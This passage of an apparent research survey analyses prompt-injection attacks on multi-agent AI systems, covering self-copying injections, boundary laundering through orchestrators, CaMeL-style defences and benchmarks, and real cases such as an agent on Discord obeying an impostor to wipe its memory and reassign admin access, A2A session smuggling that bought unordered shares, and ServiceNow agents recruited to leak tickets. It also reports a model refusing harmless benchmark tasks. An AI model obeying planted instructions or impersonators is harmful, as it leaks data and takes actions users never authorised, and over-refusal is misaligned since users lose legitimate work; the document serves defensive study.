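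A revised version tested 18 models with six malicious prompts each and found far higher rates:

| Route | Models that failed, first version | Models that failed, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned retrieval | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from another agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The revised figures appear to count every model that failed with at least one of the six prompts. The best single prompt for poisoned retrieval worked on 77.8% of models, or 14 of 18, which is one fewer than the total in the table. Giving an attacker six tries instead of one may explain much of the increase.

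The first version has numerical errors too. One table lists seven models that failed under direct injection, but another lists six, which would be 35.3%. One passage gives 46.2%, 69.2% and 84.6% for the three routes. These match 6, 9 and 11 out of 13, so they may be left over from an earlier round with fewer models. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that poisoned retrieval worked on most commercial models. That fits the revised version, where it worked on 10 of 11 closed-source models, but not the first, where it worked on three of seven.

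Lupinacci and colleagues argue that models trust other agents more than they trust users or documents. In the paper's first version, at least six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, fit this explanation: they resisted both direct injection and poisoned retrieval but obeyed another agent. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B failed only when they read the request themselves. In the revised version, direct injection worked on more models than poisoned retrieval did, so the ranking of the three routes did not hold.

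Trust may not be the whole explanation either. The second agent's instructions stated that other agents would call it to complete specific operations, so it was expected to carry out their requests. The first agent may also have reworded the request and removed its suspicious phrasing, as a database agent did in Naik and colleagues' experiment. A fairer test of trust would send the same agent identical text and change only the stated sender.

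Whether the attack succeeded depended on the agents' tools. In a further test with three models, the second agent could only check whether a network address responded. The attack failed because the agent took the address from the message and ignored the rest. When the researchers gave it a tool that could also start other programs, all three models ran the attacker's program.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

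*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) is an early demonstration of planted text that copies itself. The text contained instructions for the first agent that read it to perform a harmful task and include the same text in its message to the next agent. An attacker could then reach agents that never read anything from outside the team. The experiments used 360 combinations of user requests and attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, attacks without self-copying often failed to get past the second agent.

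Labelling each message as coming from an agent reduced the attack's success by only 5%, since a model can still follow an instruction labelled this way. Another defence inserted special symbols to distinguish agents' text from the user's. It stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari adapted the planted text, after which 76% succeeded. The two defences together stopped all the attacks tested, but the models are old and the researchers wrote the attacks by hand. The jump from 0% to 76% is a good reason to distrust any defence tested only against fixed attacks.

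### Fourteen attacks and four defences

In 2026, Paul and Nandy, in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared attacks through messages with attacks through other routes. Their test system had an orchestrator and five specialised agents that analysed financial documents. The attacker could plant content for an agent to read but did not control any agent at the start. They tested 14 attack methods in four categories:

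- **User input** (three methods) targets the orchestrator directly.
- **Tool output** (four methods) hides instructions in documents, database records or the replies of outside services.
- **Messages between agents** (four methods) uses an agent that the attacker has already compromised to mislead others.
- **Orchestrator manipulation** (three methods) misdirects tasks, corrupts the combined result or prevents the system from stopping.

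The study tested 50 attacks written for each method, 700 in total, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. It reports the highest success rate among the three models for each method, so the figures describe the worst case for fairly old models. An attack counted as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator manipulation |
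|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checking text at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricting each agent's tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detecting unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Tool output was the most dangerous route, so a company that secured only the messages between its agents would leave its largest weakness unprotected. Paul and Nandy report that the defences complement one another and together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. They added about 0.2 seconds to a task that normally took 4.8 seconds. However, the table's four rates for the combined defences average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

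The success rate for message attacks stayed at 31% with the boundary checks in place. This is puzzling because the checks limited the length of every message entering or leaving an agent, as well as looking for hidden instructions. A length limit should hinder one of the four message attacks, which sends so much text that the receiver loses its original instructions.

The researchers did not adapt their attacks to the four defences. They rewrote failed attacks until these got past the instructions in the agents' prompts, then tested the defences with a fixed set. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. The 4.2% is therefore best read as the success rate of attacks designed for a less protected system.

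### How much of the fall is due to signing?

In Paul and Nandy's experiments, signing messages and tracking their provenance cut the success rate of message attacks from 31% to 2.8%. Each message carried a signature and a record of the agent that wrote it, the task that produced it and the agents that had contributed earlier. The receiver set aside unsigned messages. Paul and Nandy tested the two measures only together, so their results can't show how much each one reduced attacks.

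How much signing and provenance each contributed to the defence depends on how the hostile messages entered the system. If the researchers inserted the messages from outside, the messages would have lacked valid signatures, so signing alone could have blocked them. If a compromised agent wrote them, the system would normally have signed them like any other message, so provenance must account for most of the defence's success. The paper describes one of its main message attacks as coming from a compromised agent, but it explains the defence's success by saying that injected instructions can't forge signatures. It gives no rule for rejecting a correctly signed message because of its history.

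The paper's account of the defence also seems incomplete. Paul and Nandy say that it prevents three of the four message attacks, but they don't include the one that overwhelms the receiver with text. That attack succeeded 28% of the time without the defence. If it had still succeeded that often and the other three had always failed, the average for the category would have been 28 ÷ 4 = 7%, well above the reported 2.8%. The defence must therefore have weakened the fourth attack too, in some way the paper doesn't describe.

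*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of signing. In the system tested, the orchestrator turned the user's request into a list of requirements, each with an exact quotation from the request. Ordinary software signed the list and later checked the team's final decision against it. When an attacker altered the list in transit, teams with unsigned lists broke the user's requirements 79.2% of the time, while teams with signed lists never did.

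The researchers then added one hostile line before the orchestrator's list was signed. The table shows how often the final decision broke a requirement despite the signature.

| Model | No attack | Hostile line before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every failure under this attack, the list was already wrong when the software signed it. A simple provenance check removed any requirement whose quotation didn't appear in the request, but it didn't prevent these failures. A check on the listed requirements can't detect one that the orchestrator has left out. The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the rates may not apply to a commercial product.

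Chen and colleagues later designed a set of checks to run before signing, including one for missing requirements. On the recorded runs, the checks blocked every decision that the hostile line had corrupted, but they also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. These results are a best case, because the researchers built the checks' word lists from the same attack templates they used in the test.

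## Formal analysis of whether secure agents make a secure system

A proof that a defence works can cover attacks nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks that were tried. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues used both methods to study CaMeL, a leading defence for single agents. They proved that a team of agents can be open to attack even when CaMeL protects every agent in it, and they built an extension that protects the whole team. In their tests, however, protecting each agent separately already stopped almost every attack.

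### How CaMeL protects one agent

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern of 2023, which gives planning and reading to separate models. A CaMeL agent has three parts:

- The **planning model** sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted data. It writes a short Python program that carries out the request.
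- The **quarantined model** reads untrusted content, for example to summarise it, but has no tools.
- The **interpreter**, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and tracks where each value came from.

Suppose a single CaMeL agent handled the hiring task. Its planning model would write a program that fetches the applicants' records, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends the summary to Julie. It would write the whole program before any part of the system opened the records. A command planted in a cover letter could corrupt the summary, but it couldn't add a step to the program that sends another email, and the quarantined model reading the letter couldn't send one itself.

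According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter also tags each value that passes through the program with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a security policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy could, for instance, stop the agent from sending applicants' details to anyone outside the hiring team.

### Agents that call other agents

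Peters-Gill and colleagues study teams in which an agent calls a sub-agent as if it were a tool, and the sub-agent treats its caller as its user. They define a hierarchical agent-as-tool system as

M = (A, H, T)

A is the set of agents, A₀ to Aₙ, and the user talks only to A₀. H records which agent may call which. It forms a tree, so every agent except A₀ has exactly one parent. T is the set of all tools in the system, and Tᵢ is the subset available to agent Aᵢ.

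In the hiring example, A₀ is the orchestrator, A₁ is the database agent and A₂ is the notification agent. H contains the pairs (A₀, A₁) and (A₀, A₂). T₀ is empty because the orchestrator has no tools besides its two sub-agents. T₁ contains a database query, and T₂ contains email and Slack.

A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, based on the results of earlier steps. It can contain branches, such as "if there are no applicants, tell Julie; otherwise send the summary". An agent or a whole system has control-flow integrity if its execution stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can then select one of the plan's branches but can't add a new one.

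A system is CaMeL-secure under a policy S if it has control-flow integrity and enforces S on every tool call. Peters-Gill and colleagues left S empty in their experiments. A system without control-flow integrity is not CaMeL-secure under any policy, and any specific policy would have affected the results.

### Where the hiring system loses its protection

Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the hiring task to three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2. They had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside email address. The attack then unfolded as follows:

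1. The orchestrator's planning model, which had seen only the user's request, wrote a program that would call the database agent, summarise its reply and pass the summary to the notification agent.
2. The database agent returned the records, including the planted text. Its planning model never saw them.
3. The orchestrator's quarantined model condensed the records, and the planted instruction survived. The interpreter still had it tagged as untrusted.
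4. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into the sentence that asked the notification agent to message Julie.
5. The notification agent's planning model read that whole sentence as its user's request. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie on Slack and also emailed it to the outsider.

The attack did not change the plans that the orchestrator and the database agent followed. The notification agent also kept CaMeL's rule, since it planned only from what its user had told it. The failure occurred between agents, where text that the orchestrator had treated as untrusted data became part of a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They give no success rate for the attack, but a single success is enough for a counterexample.

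A policy against emailing anyone outside the company would have blocked the theft, but one based on provenance probably wouldn't have, because the notification agent's interpreter had no record that the address came from the database.

Restrictions can be lost between components even when no attacker has planted text. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential properly, but it would also deliver the summary to Bob.

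### The theorem and its proof

The theorem rests on what Peters-Gill and colleagues call the expressivity assumption, which has two parts. Sub-agents count as tools in both.

(i) For any tool an agent has, some user instruction leads the agent to call that tool and return the result.

(ii) For any two tools an agent has, and any arguments to the first, some user instruction leads the agent to call the first tool with those arguments and then call the second with arguments that depend on the result. The two tools may be the same.

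They describe this assumption as mild, which seems fair, since an orchestrator that could never pass one agent's findings to another would be of little use.

According to the theorem, a system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually.

The proof starts with an agent Aᵢ that has the untrusted tool. In a tree with two or more agents, Aᵢ must have a child or a parent.

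If Aᵢ has a child, then by part (ii) some request makes Aᵢ call the tool and then send the child an instruction containing the result. The child then plans its actions from untrusted text.

If Aᵢ has a parent, part (i) provides an instruction that makes Aᵢ call the tool and return the result. By part (ii), the parent can send this instruction and then call Aᵢ again with a new instruction that contains the result, so Aᵢ plans from text that its own tool fetched.

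In both cases an agent's plan depends on untrusted data, so trusted information alone no longer determines what the system does. The hiring attack closely resembles the parent case, except that the orchestrator passes the reply to a different sub-agent.

The proof is short because the assumptions do much of the work. In particular, it treats everything a parent sends to a child as part of the child's instruction. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to three kinds of system:

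- a single agent working alone
- a team whose tools return only trusted data, such as records that no outsider can write
- a team in which no agent can put a tool's result into another agent's instruction, for example because it must choose from a list of prewritten instructions

It also doesn't cover agents that write to each other as equals or share a memory, because these agents don't form a tree. Such teams may well have the same weakness, but showing that would take another proof.

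Before this theorem, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had argued more generally that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a different version, in which two agents that can't perform a forbidden action separately can do so by pooling their capabilities.

Some protections survive delegation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that the damage an agent can do needn't grow as a task passes down a chain of agents, if software outside the models carries the limits along with the task. In the hiring example, such a limit could prevent the notification agent from gaining new powers, but it wouldn't help the agent identify which part of a message came from an applicant.

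### When protecting each agent is enough

CaMeL can still stop an attack on a team of agents if the attacker needs to change the plan of the agent that reads the planted text. Naik and colleagues' data-theft attack works this way, and it failed in all five trials that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran with CaMeL on every agent. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 100%.

The database agent's planning model writes its queries before it receives any data, so planted text can't add a query for the private table. In the hiring example, the user had already asked for every applicant's details, so the attacker only needed to add a recipient.

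Five trials are weak evidence, because an attack that worked one time in five would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Peters-Gill and colleagues also don't report how often this attack succeeds against GPT-5.2 without CaMeL. The argument from CaMeL's design is more convincing, but planted text could still reach the planning model, as in the proof, if the orchestrator sent the database agent a follow-up question that quoted the agent's first reply.

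### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL, an extension proposed by Peters-Gill and colleagues, drops the assumption that everything sent to a sub-agent is an instruction. A parent agent sends a message in ordinary language, which the sub-agent's planning model reads, and a set of named variables, whose contents that model can't see.

In the hiring example, the orchestrator would attach the summary as a variable and tell the notification agent to send it to Julie on Slack. The notification agent's planning model would write a program that fetches the variable and passes it to Slack. Julie might find strange text in her summary, but no planning model would have read it.

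The planning models are instructed to use the variables, but the protection works even if they don't. The interpreter refuses any message that depends on a tool's output. It also keeps each value's tags when the value moves to another agent, so the notification agent could apply a policy based on where the summary came from. A digital signature would have identified only the orchestrator as the sender.

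Under this rule, every agent plans using only trusted text. Replacing each sub-agent call in the orchestrator's plan with that sub-agent's plan, and repeating this down the tree, produces a single plan for the whole system that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

Every agent in the tree has to run the modified interpreter. A company could ensure this for its own agents, but it would struggle to confirm it for another provider's agent used through A2A, because the provider may not disclose how the agent works.

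ControlValve, another defence, relies more on language models. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a model first draws up a graph of permitted calls and writes rules for each one. During the task, ordinary software checks every action against the graph, and a second model judges whether the action follows the rules. If the first model writes loose rules, the gap remains open for the whole task. Multi-CaMeL avoids this judgement about content but places stricter limits on what agents may tell each other.

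### Attack rates on MultiAgentDojo

To measure the defence, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a single-agent benchmark, into MultiAgentDojo. They kept its 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, which cover office work, banking, Slack and travel. In each area they divided the tools among two to four sub-agents and added an orchestrator. The tasks remained about as hard, with average success of 71.7% compared with 71.0% for single agents.

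Combining tasks and goals gave 949 attacks for each model and defence. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

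The 0.2% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all against two older models. That is a small number for judging multi-CaMeL's advantage, and zero successes in 949 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. The better evidence is that all the successful attacks used boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL blocks by design.

In one of these attacks, the user asked the system to review two people's websites and send each person feedback. The orchestrator, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, pasted the full text of a site into its instruction to the Slack agent. The Slack agent followed a command planted in that text and sent a link to a third person.

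Peters-Gill and colleagues contrast this with a run of the same task under multi-CaMeL, which they count as a success. In that run, the planning model wrote the feedback, including praise for a clean design, before the program had opened either website. No attack succeeded, but the user didn't really get what they had asked for. The two runs also demonstrate the separate channels poorly, because the feedback in the safe run contained no text from the websites.

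### A broad theorem and a rate of 0.2%

The theorem covers almost every useful team of this type, yet individual CaMeL let through only one attack in about 500. These results are compatible because the theorem proves that some request would let untrusted text into an agent's instructions, while the benchmark averages over a fixed set of requests, many of which may never do so.

Even where a route exists, an attack succeeds only if the planted text survives any summarising, the sub-agent that receives it has the tool the attacker wants to use, and that sub-agent's model follows it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the defences could not improve its results.

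An attacker who knows how a company works could do much better than the benchmark's average. If a hiring system always passes a summary of cover letters to an agent that can send email, each cover letter gives the attacker another try. That company would learn less from the 0.2% than from searching its own system for places where one agent's findings enter another agent's instructions.

GPT-5.5's 0.0% may not last against determined attackers either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

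### The cost in completed tasks

Both versions of CaMeL make agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on MultiAgentDojo without attacks and on AssetOpsBench, a test in which an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They left out 29 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks because the necessary data didn't exist. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed.

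| Model | AssetOpsBench: none | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: none | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

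Most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional loss from multi-CaMeL modest, averaging 3.2 percentage points on AssetOpsBench. That average includes a 16-point drop for GPT-4.1 and a 6-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They note that the confidence intervals overlap for every model, but this doesn't prove that the results are equal, and chance alone would rarely produce a drop as large as GPT-4.1's.

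Claude Fable 5 scored low on MultiAgentDojo because it often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% with no defence and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues write that it refused the other 52 of the 97 tasks, but it completed about 67 with no defence, so the 52 probably include every task that it refused in at least one of the three settings.

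Stronger models generally lost less of their ability to complete tasks, which is encouraging for the approach, but on these figures the tradeoff is still unattractive for some of them. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks on MultiAgentDojo, although no attack had succeeded against it without a defence. A company that accepted this loss would be doing so for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. GPT-4.1 gained far more security, but completed fewer than a third as many tasks as it had without the defence.

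Most failures happened because the planning model had to plan every step before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another tool can call it, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already written into its program. Some AssetOpsBench runs failed less visibly, when a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for similar ones, which the orchestrator's program then used as if it were the data requested. Both defences also required Peters-Gill and colleagues to document the exact format of every tool's output in advance.

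Security policies would probably add to these drawbacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes in AgentDojo. This is partly due to label creep, in which a "sensitive" label spreads to everything derived from the original data until the policy blocks harmless actions.

A central orchestrator can make label creep worse because so much information passes through it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of five working agents on tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive. Compared with an ideal arrangement, the share of calls that carried a sensitive label was about five percentage points higher in a hub-and-spoke team and about three points higher in a ring. The simulation labels an entire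 agent once it has seen sensitive data, whereas CaMeL labels individual values, so multi-CaMeL might have less label creep.

### False data inside a permitted plan

Control-flow integrity limits what a system does, but it doesn't ensure that the data is accurate. An applicant could plant text that leads the quarantined model to leave a rival out of the summary. The notification agent would still send one Slack message to Julie, as planned, and Julie would interview the wrong person.

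False data can also decide which branch of a plan the system takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for every pop-up and error in advance, and its plans average about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. A fake cookie notice can lead the agent to click on an advertisement, because the plan already includes a step for dismissing cookie notices.

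*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that succeeded 87.8% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent with no separate planner. This is a harsh test, because the researchers designed the attacks to exploit branches and CaMeL-NOVA runs without CaMeL's data policies. Still, it shows that control-flow integrity alone can achieve little when a permitted plan already contains a harmful option.

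Their own defence, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent sees any untrusted data. A branch for paying a bill might allow payment only to a named company and for a stated amount. Software then checks every outgoing request against the branch's limits. COBRA stopped all the attacks in the benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks. It doesn't check whether the information that selected a branch was true, so an attacker could still trigger a payment that the limits allow.

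A plan can also exceed the user's wishes even when none of the data is false. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an orchestrator that is allowed to buy one item and asks two purchasing agents to buy one each. Each agent stays within its own limit, but the user could end up with two items. Preventing this requires a shared record of what the team has already spent or reserved.

### Stronger guarantees and gaps in the tracking

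Garby and colleagues identify a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter that multi-CaMeL inherits. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. But anyone who sees "yes" knows that the balance is high. The same gap could let a value that depends on untrusted data keep a trusted label, and multi-CaMeL would then allow it into an instruction.

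The argument for multi-CaMeL assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency. This finding doesn't refute the argument, but it means that the current software may not fully satisfy that assumption. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak a secret one bit at a time by retrying failed programs, but multi-CaMeL doesn't retry them.

They propose a stricter property, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Roughly, changing the untrusted inputs must not change the probabilities of the system's visible actions, except by affecting whether it finishes. This rules out branch steering, which control-flow integrity permits. They proved the property for a small agent programming language and checked the proof by computer. An agent written in that language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks, while completing about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL does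 without its policies.

Such a strict property would also forbid some useful behaviour unless the designer adds explicit exceptions. For example, an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests has to let a stranger's message influence what it does. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares an agent with an imaginary copy that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the copy. The paper's computer-checked proofs cover several designs, including the dual-LLM pattern, but not systems with more than one agent.

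## Documented cases in live and commercial systems

The experiments and proofs described so far used systems that researchers had built or configured for testing, but researchers have also found the same kinds of misplaced trust in software that companies and the public were already using. ServiceNow and Google each repaired flaws that could have let an outsider trigger a powerful agent, and a social network for AI agents exposed 1.5 million login tokens to anyone on the internet. None of the cases below includes a confirmed criminal attack on an orchestration layer, but public records would not include attacks that victims never noticed or never disclosed.

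### Four grades of case

News reports use the word "attack" for anything from a staged test to a break-in. Four grades make the cases easier to compare:

- **A researcher's demonstration** shows that an attack works in a setting the researcher controls.
- **A vulnerability confirmed by the vendor** is a flaw that the company responsible for the product has accepted as real.
- **An exposure in a running service** means that outsiders could reach real users' data or accounts, whether or not anyone did so.
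- **Exploitation by a real attacker** means that someone used the weakness against a victim without permission.

The grade shows how close a case came to real victims, not how dangerous the weakness was.

| Case | Grade | What the system wrongly trusted | Reply and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test agents on Discord, February 2026 | Demonstration | A display name | The researchers proposed checking a permanent user ID |
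| A hostile partner agent using A2A, late 2025 | Demonstration | A partner's extra requests during a task | No vendor had a flaw to repair |
| ServiceNow agents that recruit one another, November 2025 | Demonstration | Text in a stranger's ticket | ServiceNow called the behaviour intended and clarified its documentation |
| MS-Agent, a toolkit for building agents, March 2026 | Demonstration, with an official warning | A filter for dangerous commands | No reply and no patch when the warning appeared |
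| Impersonation of ServiceNow users, October 2025 | Confirmed by the vendor | A shared secret and an email address | ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed a powerful agent |
| Agents in a Google code repository, June 2026 | Confirmed by the vendor | Comments from an agent with a trusted account | Google removed or hardened the automation |
| Moltbook, a social network for agents, January 2026 | Exposure | Anyone who used a key published on the website | Moltbook closed the access in about three hours |

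### A false owner on Discord

One of the simplest published cases of identity spoofing required only a new display name. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes six agents that ran around the clock, each on its own virtual machine. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a human owner with administrative control, but other people could also message it on Discord or by email. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

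One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account's user ID stays the same when its display name changes, so Ash noticed the mismatch and refused again.

The researcher next opened a new private channel with Ash under the false name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or to its own warnings about the researcher. Ash judged ownership mainly by the display name and the tone of the messages, and it accepted the researcher as Chris. On the impostor's instructions, it wiped the files holding its memory, tool settings and personality, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. The paper's summary also lists a system shutdown, although the caption of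 the published screenshot describes Ash only as beginning to prepare one.

Ash probably refused in the first channel because the same ID appeared under two names, not because it could identify which ID belonged to Chris. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions so the agent can check it in every channel. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also takes requests by email or through other services would need a reliable ID for each one.

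In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to pose as Chris, falsely told Ash that a named person was planning violence, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension blocked the post. Within minutes, members of the laboratory were asking about the message.

In another case, a researcher gained lasting control over Ash without impersonating anyone. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document. After accepting it once, Ash treated every later change as one of its own rules and never checked who had made it. When the researcher added invented holidays with special instructions, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down, removed people from the server, and sent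 another agent the link without being asked.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues were looking for unknown weaknesses, which a single example can demonstrate, and they published selected cases instead of repeated trials. The impersonation case involved one agent running one model. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own instructions, which a careful company wouldn't allow. They also had no central orchestrator, so the study is better evidence about false identities and the spread of bad instructions between peer agents than about redirecting an orchestrator.

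Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which the attack failed or the agents behaved well. For instance, the agents recognised a malicious broadcast as a policy violation and refused to help forge an email. In one case, two agents warned each other about a suspicious request. That exchange inspired the false-accusation test, because agents that share warnings may also pass on false claims about each other.

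### A hostile partner agent

In the Discord cases, people attacked an agent by writing to it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how another agent could attack after a normal introduction. In its demonstration, a financial assistant used A2A to ask a hostile research assistant for market news. Before delivering the news, the research assistant sent the financial assistant extra requests as though they were part of the task. Unit 42 calls this technique agent session smuggling.

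In one test, a series of harmless-looking questions led the financial assistant to disclose its instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In another, it bought ten shares that the user hadn't ordered. The intermediate messages appeared in a display meant for developers, so the user of an ordinary product would probably have seen only the final news summary.

The financial assistant wrongly treated every request from its partner during the task as part of the task. A2A makes the attack easier because agents can remember earlier messages in a long conversation, so a hostile agent can adapt its requests to the answers it gets. Unit 42 says this isn't a flaw in A2A itself, since any protocol that keeps conversation history would allow the same attack. Unit 42 had not seen the attack used outside its own tests. It built both agents, gave no success rate, and assumed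 in the share-buying test that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had.

Besides signed agent cards, Unit 42 mainly recommends asking the user to approve sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a phone notification. In the second test, the user would have seen a request to approve a share purchase after asking only for news.

A hostile partner can also act before any conversation starts. The conference talk *One Agent to Rule Them All* presents an attack through an agent's card, similar to the one Keysight tested.

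### Recruiting a stronger agent through a ticket

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to manage IT requests and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find and call one another even if no developer has linked them, a feature called agent discovery. The security company AppOmni found that an attacker could exploit this feature by planting text that makes the agent reading it call a more powerful agent.

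In a test of ServiceNow, Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's security research, created a user who could file support tickets but couldn't read other people's. He planted instructions in one of this user's tickets. When an administrator triggered a harmless agent to process the ticket, the instructions led it to enlist a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the original ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

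The agents ran with the administrator's privileges instead of the ticket writer's, which made them confused deputies. Naik and colleagues' data theft worked in much the same way but targeted a commercial product. In other tests, planted text led agents to email records to an outsider or to give a malicious user administrator rights.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The case remains a demonstration, although ServiceNow agreed with AppOmni about how the product worked. Costello likewise told The Hacker News (2025) that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. Customers have to protect themselves because there is no patch to install.

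Three defaults made the attack easier. The available language models supported discovery, ServiceNow placed agents in the same team when a customer deployed them to the same chat assistant, and it marked published agents as discoverable. The attack also needed tools that could act without a person's approval, which AppOmni describes as a setting that customers control. An organisation that kept the default discovery settings but required approval for every change to a record would have been much harder to attack. AppOmni also recommends putting agents into small teams for specific tasks, so that an agent that reads strangers' tickets can't reach one that edits confidential records.

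### An impostor who could approve every step

Human approval would not have stopped another attack that AppOmni found in ServiceNow, because the attacker could pose as the approver. AppOmni calls the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

ServiceNow added a way for outside agents to send requests to its own agents. Each request included a secret, which worked like a password and showed that the request came from an approved service, and an email address, which identified the user. But ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, and anyone could find or guess an administrator's email address. The software didn't ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone, so an outsider who knew the secret and a user's email address could act as that user without their password.

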